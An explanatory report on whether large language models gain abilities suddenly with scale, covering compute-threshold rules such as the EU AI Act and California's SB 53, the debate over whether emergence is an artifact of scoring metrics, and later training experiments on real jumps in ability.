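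Compute is also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Trager and colleagues point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy, while a chip can have only one owner at a time. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator has few developers to watch. It may be able to check that a training run used the hardware the developer declared. Data centre operators could report customers who train large models, which would help catch a developer that split a run between providers to stay below the threshold.

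Trager and colleagues note that the capability of leading models tends to rise smoothly with training compute, but they also call the capabilities of frontier AI potentially unpredictable. Both claims can be true if the first is about general capability and the second is about particular abilities, and a compute threshold relies only on the claim about general capability.

None of the thresholds marks a point where dangerous abilities are known to begin. In the 2022 list of few-shot abilities, six of the seven examples appeared below 10^24 FLOP and the other at 2.5 × 10^24. A rule starting at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, like the later laws, would have missed all seven. Those abilities were harmless, but the comparison shows that lawmakers did not base their thresholds on evidence about emergence. They chose round numbers near or above the largest training runs of the time, which also exempted smaller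 developers.

A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models to fall below it over time. The UK government cites estimates that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. If that rate continued, a developer in late 2026 could match a model from late 2023 with an eighth of the compute. Abilities that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would then take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far below a threshold of 10^26.

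California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a different objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, and that rules for only the largest ones might give the public a false sense of security. This is a good reason not to assume that models below a threshold are safe, but a weaker reason to abandon thresholds, because a regulator without one would have to examine every model or wait for someone to discover a danger.

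### From proposals to rules

The table shows the main rules that followed, with their status in December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Who tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer, which reports the results to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk (2024) | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The developer | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
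| EU code of practice (2025) | As in the Act, for developers that sign | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators | Voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer, which discloses any outside testing | In force since January 2026 |
| US tests of hacking ability (2026) | Advanced cyber capabilities | The government, with early access from the developer | Voluntary, finalised in August 2026 |

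Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley summit, covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or carrying out powerful cyberattacks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The reference to modification takes account of latent abilities, but nobody can check for those in a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore used compute thresholds until officials could work out better technical criteria. The threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one, which suggests that the same amount of compute can mean very different levels of danger in different kinds of model.

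Developers had to tell the government what training they planned, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in red-team tests. The order did not require them to pass a test before release or allow the government to block a release. It was the first binding American rule to follow from these debates, and it lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

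The EU AI Act uses both capability and compute to decide which general-purpose models have "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, they can know this before training ends because they have to allocate the computing power in advance. The preamble also makes the argument from undetected abilities, acknowledging that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after its release.

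Once the Act applies, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The preamble calls for evaluation particularly before the model first goes on the market. The Commission's July 2025 code of practice explains these duties in more detail. It lists four risks to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, and for testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as realistic misusers could.

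The code therefore follows the argument from unpredictability more closely than any other rule. It covers known dangers, abilities that a weak test would miss, and surprises that nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show its compliance in another way.

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires less of developers but keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold includes compute spent on later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving more of the training to that stage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.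 When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe specific tests, so its value depends largely on whether public scrutiny pushes developers to test well.

In August 2026, federal agencies finalised the newest American scheme, a set of voluntary tests of hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. The case for these tests is that people could misuse an ability that developers already expect, and it would be just as strong if every improvement were gradual. Whether the scheme applies to a model also depends on the model's hacking ability. This brings back a circular problem that compute thresholds avoid, because someone has to assess that ability before anyone can tell whether the model is covered. The problem is manageable for one well-defined ability, which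 a developer can measure repeatedly during training, but the scheme does nothing to reveal a dangerous ability unrelated to hacking.

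## The claim that emergence is an artifact of the metric

About a month after the open letter warned of "emergent capabilities", three Stanford University researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the best-known examples may not have been sudden. They proposed that a model can get steadily better at a task while its score stays near zero and then jumps, because of how researchers calculate the score. The jump would then be a metric artifact, meaning it comes from the scoring and not from a sudden change in the models. They define an emergent ability as a change in a model family's outputs that is both sharp and unpredictable, and they question both the sharpness and the unpredictability.

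### How steady progress can look like a jump

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss per token of

loss = (N / c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so that loss falls as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this formula for illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Because loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token, the chance of a correct token is

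p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

This rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows.

Now take an answer that is L tokens long, such as the digits of a sum. Under exact match, the model scores 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If it has the same chance of getting each token right, and a mistake on one token doesn't affect the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

A tester could instead use token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the average is

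edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

Edit distance falls in a straight line as p rises, while accuracy stays low until p is fairly high. The table shows both for a five-token answer, along with the model size needed to reach each value of p if α were −0.5.

| Chance of a correct token (p) | Model size, relative to the first row | Accuracy | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 17% | 1.5 |
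| 0.9 | 43 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 518 | 86% | 0.15 |

The model in the first row gets half the digits right, but a tester who looked only at accuracy would think it could barely add.

The rise in accuracy is not very steep, since going from 3 to 59 per cent takes a 43-fold increase in size. It looks like a jump when there are few models to plot. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference. With the same exponent, a 26-fold increase in size would raise the accuracy of a model with p = 0.5 from 3 to 51 per cent in a single step.

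With model size on a logarithmic axis, this formula gives an accuracy curve of the same shape for every L. A longer answer only moves the curve to the right, so exact match doesn't make the rise steeper. With α = −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens in a row right as often as a smaller model gets one right. Miranda, interviewed in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), also points out that the formula predicts a sharp rise even for a single token. Exact match adds a long flat stretch before the rise. A model that guesses digits at random gets a tenth of them right, which shows up in the edit distance, but it gets five in a row right only once in 100,000 attempts.

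Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent mistakes is false. If a model that gets one digit right tends to get the others right too, its accuracy will be higher than p^L. This probably matters little, because the argument depends only on the general shape of the curve.

It matters much more whether p rises smoothly on the task in question. Average loss can fall smoothly while the loss on sums hardly changes and then drops. The derivation therefore shows that steady progress *could* look like a jump, but only measurements can establish whether progress on a particular task was steady.

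### Multiple-choice questions

Many reported jumps come from multiple-choice tests, where the model often has to produce only one token. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to a different feature of the scoring. The usual rule gives a point if the model assigns more probability to the correct option than to any other, so each question scores either 0 or 1. The Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. For a question with two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better.

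Suppose that four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51 to the correct option. They score 0, 0, 0 and 1 under the usual rule, although the last model is hardly better than the third. Their Brier scores improve steadily, from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24.

This explains a jump on one question better than it explains a jump on a benchmark. A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and if models reach the halfway mark on different questions at different sizes, the average will rise gradually. The average jumps only if models reach that mark on many questions at about the same size. That may well happen when the questions are very similar, but the explanation would still be incomplete.

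### What a small test set hides

A score near zero can also mean that the tester asked too few questions. If p is 0.3, accuracy on a five-token answer is 0.24 per cent, so a test with 100 questions will produce no correct answers about 78 per cent of the time. The tester would probably report that the model can't do the task, even though its accuracy is more than 200 times what random guessing would achieve on five digits.

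The tester would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one fully correct answer. Counting correct digits needs far fewer questions, because 100 answers contain 500 digits, of which the model would get about 150 right, compared with 50 for a model that guessed.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, some of the flat stretches in the 2022 graphs hid gradual improvements that were too small for the test to detect.

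### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3, partly because the public could query it. They asked four versions of the model, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples.

When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, as in the 2022 papers. Edit distance for the same outputs improved steadily. This is good evidence that scoring matters, because the models and their answers were the same in both cases.

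They also generated more test questions. Even under exact match, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance on both tasks. As the answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion, as the two formulas predict.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not convinced. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they describe the edit-distance curves as irregular. They also object that the graph with the extra questions plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10 to 100 per cent look the same size as a rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Finally, they note that Schaeffer and colleagues reported no error bounds or statistical tests for the claim that their formula matches the data.

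The complaint about the scale seems only partly fair. A logarithmic scale is a reasonable way to show that small models do better than chance, and the formula predicts a large gain in accuracy for the largest model. But with only four models, and much of the gain falling in the 26-fold gap below 175 billion parameters, the results can't show whether p rose smoothly or jumped within that gap. The experiment does show that the smaller models had some of the ability, which is enough to cast doubt on two of the most famous examples of emergence.

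### Counting metrics in BIG-bench

Most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were private in early 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears suddenly in a model family, the jump should be visible under every reasonable metric, whereas jumps caused by the choice of metric should appear mostly under a few metrics.

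"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" looked for jumps in performance using the BIG-bench team's measure of breakthroughness, which it renamed the "emergence score". At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. The paper repeated the analysis with abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent by hand. These abilities appeared under only four metrics, and over 92 per cent of them appeared under either exact match or the usual rule for grading multiple-choice questions.

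According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that scores between 20 and 100 could reasonably count too. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Dividing the range of 85 points by the typical step of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5, despite the leap from 20 to 90 per cent. That score is also below their own suggested cut-off of 20, so the problem lies more in the formula than in the threshold of 100.

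These criticisms barely weaken the overall result, because Wei's hand-made labels don't depend on the formula and yield almost the same metrics. But the 92 per cent figure is striking only if those two metrics account for a much smaller share of all BIG-bench results. If nine tasks in ten used one of them, one would expect nine in ten emergent abilities to appear under them whatever the cause.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps may be flukes. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They estimate roughly a million combinations, but these figures multiply to 88,000, and few tasks use every metric. Still, anyone who searches thousands of noisy curves will find some that look like sudden breakthroughs.

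For a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump under the usual multiple-choice rule and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test, and they think one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

### Making a jump on purpose

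If a metric can create the appearance of emergence, researchers should be able to produce that appearance in models where nobody had reported it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with small image-processing networks. They knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models, which researchers usually score with more gradual metrics.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to compress small photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a metric that counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cut-off. With suitable cut-offs, the same networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images.

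They did something similar with networks that recognise handwriting. Accuracy on single characters or digits rose gradually with network size, but when a network had to classify several images correctly to earn a point, scores stayed low and then rose steeply. One of these experiments used transformers, the type of network behind large language models.

Miranda described this to AIhub as an intervention, because the researchers changed only the metric and the jump appeared. The result proves that a metric can cause a jump by itself, but it can't prove that the metric caused the jump in any particular ability of a language model.

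### What Schaeffer and colleagues claimed

The final version of the paper claims only that, for a fixed task and model family, a researcher can choose a metric that creates a jump in the score or one that removes it. A jump is therefore not by itself evidence of a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that language models "cannot display emergent abilities". The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and many people took it as a refutation of emergence.

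*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* softened its claim between versions. In the preprint, the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but in the conference version it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The paper also came to accept that other explanations could be true alongside its own. For example, the power law for loss might itself change at certain scales. Or training data might consist of many separate skills, with larger networks learning more of them, so a task that needs several becomes possible only once a network has them all.

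They also didn't dispute that large models can do things small ones can't, or argue that accuracy is a bad metric. In a statement to the press, they compared using accuracy to judging baseball players by whether their average hit exceeds 325 feet. Most players would score 0 and the best would score 1. They consider this a valid measure, as long as nobody is surprised by the gap.

Some accounts went much further. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news item from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, concludes that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. It also gives the number of metrics as 29 instead of 39. According to CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the 2022 paper on emergence.

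The three researchers share responsibility for this with journalists and politicians. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". In Vice's *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers*, the three say they found "no giant leap of capability", and they contrast this with the fear that the next model might unexpectedly turn deceptive or malicious. Their experiments covered arithmetic, a few BIG-bench tasks and image recognition, but not deception. Their derivation doesn't guarantee that dangerous abilities would develop as steadily as GPT-3's ability to add.

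The 2022 researchers had already raised the basic idea themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues turned it into specific predictions and tested them.

### Whether partial credit is worth anything

Wei replied within a week of the preprint, arguing that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary. Anderljung and colleagues make the same point in an appendix to their paper on regulation, with the example that a self-driving car should be judged by how often it crashes.

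Miranda answers that schools don't mark arithmetic this way. A pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because one slip doesn't mean the pupil can't do maths. The two sides are describing different purposes. A teacher wants to know what a pupil has learned, and a researcher who wants to forecast the next model is in a similar position, but a customer or an attacker cares only whether the model succeeds.

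The point about exact answers shows that a jump in accuracy can be important, but not that it is unpredictable. A forecaster who knew that p was rising steadily and that the task needed five correct tokens could use the formula to predict the accuracy. Wei accepts this in principle, and writes that a smooth metric would be very significant if people could use it to predict the metric they care about. In May 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth metric made this possible.

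Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scores which had already jumped look smooth under another metric. They did not use GPT-3's smaller versions to forecast the accuracy of the largest one and then check the result. CSET makes the related criticism that researchers devised the smoother metrics only after they had discovered the jumps.

Longer tasks make such a forecast harder even when the theory holds. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that emergence isn't just a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require many steps in a row to succeed. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 98 per cent of the time, it will finish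 the task 13 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 37 per cent of the time, so an error of one percentage point in forecasting the success rate per step can change the forecast for the whole task nearly threefold.

### Choosing the right metric in advance

To use the formula, a forecaster also has to know what to measure. Digits are an obvious choice for addition, but it is debatable whether even they measure skill at arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has an edit distance of only one but is wrong by 7,000. This is a good objection to grading arithmetic by edit distance, but a weaker one to using it for forecasting, since the metric would only need to improve steadily and help predict when the whole answer will be right.

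Anderljung and colleagues think it is often impossible to know the right continuous metric beforehand. They ask whether a wrong answer is "less wrong" when it is numerically close or when it results from a single mistaken operation. Suppose one model answers 60 ÷ 5 with 13 and another answers with 300. The first is off by only one, but the second multiplied instead of dividing, so it may be closer to the right method. A forecaster who measures numerical error and one who counts mistaken operations would disagree about which model is about to succeed, and would make different predictions for the next model.

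Finding a continuous metric is harder for more complex tasks. CSET describes an experiment in which the RAND Corporation had groups of researchers, some with access to a language model, spend hundreds of hours writing and scoring plans for biological attacks. The models of the time didn't seem to help. It is far from obvious which continuous metric would have shown how close they were to helping, because an attack plan isn't made up of tokens that are each right or wrong.

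In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. In that sense, she considers the abilities still unpredictable. She seems right about what forecasters could do in 2023. Schaeffer's paper gives a plausible reason for the jumps and a sensible place to look for early signs, but not a method for predicting them.

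### Tasks that stay sharp

Wei also gave examples of jumps that smoother metrics don't remove. The most important is the BIG-bench task of converting between phonetic symbols and ordinary spelling. Wei and colleagues plotted the loss on this task and found a large kink where it suddenly started to fall faster. Schaeffer and colleagues derive everything else from the loss, so exact match can't have caused the kink. The assumption that p rises smoothly seems to be false on this task.

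Other examples are weaker, because a metric that gives partial credit isn't necessarily smooth. Wei plotted several partial-credit metrics from BIG-bench and found that performance still rose sharply at the same scale. Berti and colleagues add that Steinhardt had found a jump in French-to-English translation under a metric called BLEU. BLEU compares the sequences of one, two, three and four words in a translation with those in a reference text, and the total is zero if any of the four results is zero. A perfect three-word translation can therefore score zero, because it contains no sequence of four words. Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate changes only slightly.

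On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it suddenly improves. Wei doubts that any change of metric would make this look smooth or predictable, and the formula supports him for exact match. If p rises steadily, p^L rises too, however slowly at first, so exact match can hide early progress but can't make it look like decline. The way the models approach the task must change with size.

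These cases rule out the strongest reading of the paper, that the metric accounts for every jump. The arithmetic examples still don't show emergence, because GPT-3's smaller versions already had some of the ability. Neither Wei nor Schaeffer and colleagues trained new language models to find out how many of the other reported abilities resemble addition and how many resemble the phonetic task.

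## Later experiments on whether the jumps are real

Several groups have since trained new models to look for jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts that apparent jumps will become gradual under a continuous metric, such as the probability of the right answer. According to the paper, a discontinuity in that metric would count against the prediction. By that test, some jumps are real, but the clearest ones appear while a small model is training, not between finished models of different sizes.

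### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a saved copy about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same basic design and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Training the largest took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 took, so these results come from the same range of compute as the 2022 evidence.

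On eight of 12 benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was the same.

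Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option started to rise at the same threshold. The Brier score began improving earlier, but they argue that this early improvement reflects no ability. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four options. A model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly distributed, while one that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 indicates ability, and the models reached that only after passing the threshold.

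The same objection applies to the BIG-bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. The Brier score improved smoothly on these tasks, but Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. Their calculation depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score. Even if that guess is wrong, a smooth curve is no evidence of a growing ability when most of the scores on it are worse than chance.

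In this result, scores climb gradually from a clear starting point rather than leaping. The pattern may also have more to do with the test's format than with the model's knowledge. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that on a lettered multiple-choice test, a model must find the right answer and then match it to the right letter. A model could know that corn is yellow and still fail to answer "A". But format can't be the whole explanation, because one of the reading benchmarks has a similar format and improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four late benchmarks improved late because they are harder. GSM8K doesn't use letters, but they scored it only by exact match, so its threshold could still be an artifact of the metric.

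### What the loss threshold does to claims about size

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Suppose that the ability appears below a loss of η, and that for a fixed amount of training data the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The model then has the ability only if

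N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This reproduces the 2022 pattern of a threshold in size, but the threshold holds only for that amount of data. With more data, a smaller model can reach the same loss. For example, the 6-billion-parameter models trained on up to 250 billion tokens stayed near chance on the four late benchmarks, while the one trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold.

Model size still matters, because more data can't make up for every reduction in parameters. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, a model with N parameters can't get its loss below E + A/N^α even with unlimited data. If that floor is above η, the model will never have the ability.

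The new definition has two practical drawbacks. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, so a loss of 2.2 means something different for another developer's models. And if a developer's models all have flat scores on a task, those scores don't show whether a loss threshold is close or exists at all.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

A random seed is a number that determines a model's starting parameters and, usually, the order of its training data. Researchers mostly train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measured the seed's effect. In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and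 one that had not.

Clusters can turn a gradual change into an apparent jump. Suppose that failed runs score 5 per cent, successful runs score 95 per cent, and the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Model | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 80% | 77% | 95% |

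Someone who trained one model of each size could easily see results like those in the last column and report a breakthrough. Similarly, in the addition experiment, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The average of many runs can also jump if the chance of success changes quickly.

Luck in training can also make scores fall as models grow, a pattern that Wei had argued no metric could explain. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout, and the average fell only because runs became less likely to succeed.

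The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous error score. They took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. An all-or-nothing metric can split one cluster of similar runs into two at a pass mark, but a continuous metric will show those runs as a single cluster. If instead half the runs assign the hardest digit a probability of 0.99 and the other half assign it 0.1, their losses are about 0.01 and 2.3, with no runs in between, so the gap comes from differences between the models rather than from the scoring.

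Using the hardest token does emphasise failure, but the researchers chose it because mistakes are rare in a long answer and an average over all the digits would hide them. The clusters are easier to understand in a different experiment, on English grammar, where the training examples fitted two rules for forming a question. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that moves the main verb produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while one that moves the first verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100 per cent on such sentences and some scored zero, because they had learned one rule or the other and there is little in between.

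The researchers couldn't afford to train large language models 80 times, so they took two existing Qwen2.5 models, reset the last layers to random values and trained them further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 per cent of the data, scores from runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25 per cent or more. The losses also formed clusters, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single cluster (p < 0.001). Nearly all runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25 per cent or higher.

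This is the closest the study comes to real language models, but it has several weaknesses. The cluster near zero is well below chance, so those models failed to give a valid letter, which again is mostly a matter of format. The runs shared nearly all their starting weights. The larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one twice, so they differed in more than size.

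### Jumps during training

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar effects in models given ordinary language training from scratch. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a series of numbers that had appeared once earlier in the prompt. The probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is a continuous metric, so the scoring can't explain the jump.

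The jump came at different times for different seeds, but on average it came earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The larger models learned it faster and more reliably, which a developer who compared finished models might mistake for an ability that emerges with size.

Baherwani and colleagues also identified a cause. A transformer contains many attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Just before the leap, the important heads spread their attention almost evenly. Just after it, some focused on the previous token and others on the token to be copied. When the researchers transferred the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy into the earlier one, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This is strong evidence of a change inside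 the network, at least for simple tasks in models with under a billion parameters. But the main tests used only one prompt per task. When the researchers used several, the ability appeared at slightly different times for each prompt, which would make a benchmark average rise more gradually.

The overall loss can stay smooth throughout. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped training examples whose loss changed in similar ways and found frequent breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes a simple model of this, in which a network learns separate skills one at a time. If pᵢ is how often the text calls for skill i, then

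loss ≈ sum of pᵢ over the skills the model has not yet learned

Each new skill lowers the loss slightly. With thousands of skills, these small drops add up to a smooth curve, even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

A sudden change can also be predictable. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a formula for the number of training steps before they form:

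U = e^13.5 × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.59)

B is the number of sequences the model processes at each step, and C is their length in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of steps by about 28 per cent, and doubling C reduces it by about a third. The formula accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.968).

### Tasks that need a minimum number of layers

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, describes a task that small networks can't do at all. The network must follow a chain of references, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b", and give the value of c. Muşat proves that answering directly after a chain of D steps takes at least log₃(2D) layers. The proof assumes that one position in the text can draw on another only if they already share some information, and that it then gets everything the other holds. Under these assumptions, the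 number of steps a position has covered can at most triple with each layer. A chain of five steps needs at least three layers, and one of 14 needs at least four.

Muşat considers this a very strong argument against the claim that emergence is a mirage. But Schaeffer and colleagues never disputed that large models can do things small ones can't. The minimum number of layers also rises too slowly with chain length to matter much for large models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that Du and colleagues trained has 24 layers, which under this formula is enough for a chain of about 140 billion steps. Real networks need more layers than the minimum, but this limit alone can't explain why a model with dozens of layers would fail on a short chain. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can also follow longer chains, because it goes through all its layers again for each token.

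The training experiments may be more relevant to large models. Muşat trained 64 networks with one to eight layers and graded them on every step of the chain. Later steps were harder to learn and required more layers. Another 64 networks were graded only on the final answer, and all of them failed on a three-step chain, regardless of their number of layers. A network could be large enough for the task and still not learn it unless it was also trained on easier versions. A large model may therefore gain such an ability only if its training data happens to include the easier steps.

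### A reported phase transition in a very small model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. They generated text throughout training and counted a string of letters as correct if it was a word in the training text. The average length of the correct words stayed at about 1.5 characters for a long time, then rose quickly to about 2.5, with no similar jump in the loss. The rise came around the time that the variety of incorrect words peaked and began to collapse.

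Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words and calculated

D = variance of the number of correct words per window / mean number per window

If correct words occurred independently at random, their count would roughly follow a Poisson distribution and D would be about 1. After the transition, D settled below 1, meaning correct words had become more evenly spread. Because several measures changed together, Hong and Hong conclude that the transition is not an artifact of the metric.

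The evidence for this conclusion is weak. All these measures count a string as either a word or not a word, and one wrong character can make it fail. Steady progress on characters could therefore produce a sudden rise in correct words while the loss stays smooth, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted. The experiment also covers only one model size, so it can't show what happens as models grow.

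### How far small networks resemble large ones

Experiments on small networks can show that sudden learning is possible and how it works, but not how common it is in frontier models. A small network usually learns one task, while a large model learns many at once, and these may help or interfere with each other. Luck may also matter less in larger models. In the Pythia experiments, it mattered most for models that were barely large enough for the task. If the same is true of frontier models, luck would mainly affect the abilities they are barely large enough to learn, which are also the ones a developer is least sure about. Nobody can check this directly, because it would take dozens of frontier training runs that differ only in their random seed.

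### Whether in-context learning explains the jumps away

According to Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded that supposedly emergent abilities are "not truly emergent" but result from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. In-context learning is a model's use of instructions or examples in the prompt to work out what to do, without any change to its weights. Lu and colleagues also suggested that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions leads it to use in-context learning implicitly, even without examples in the prompt.

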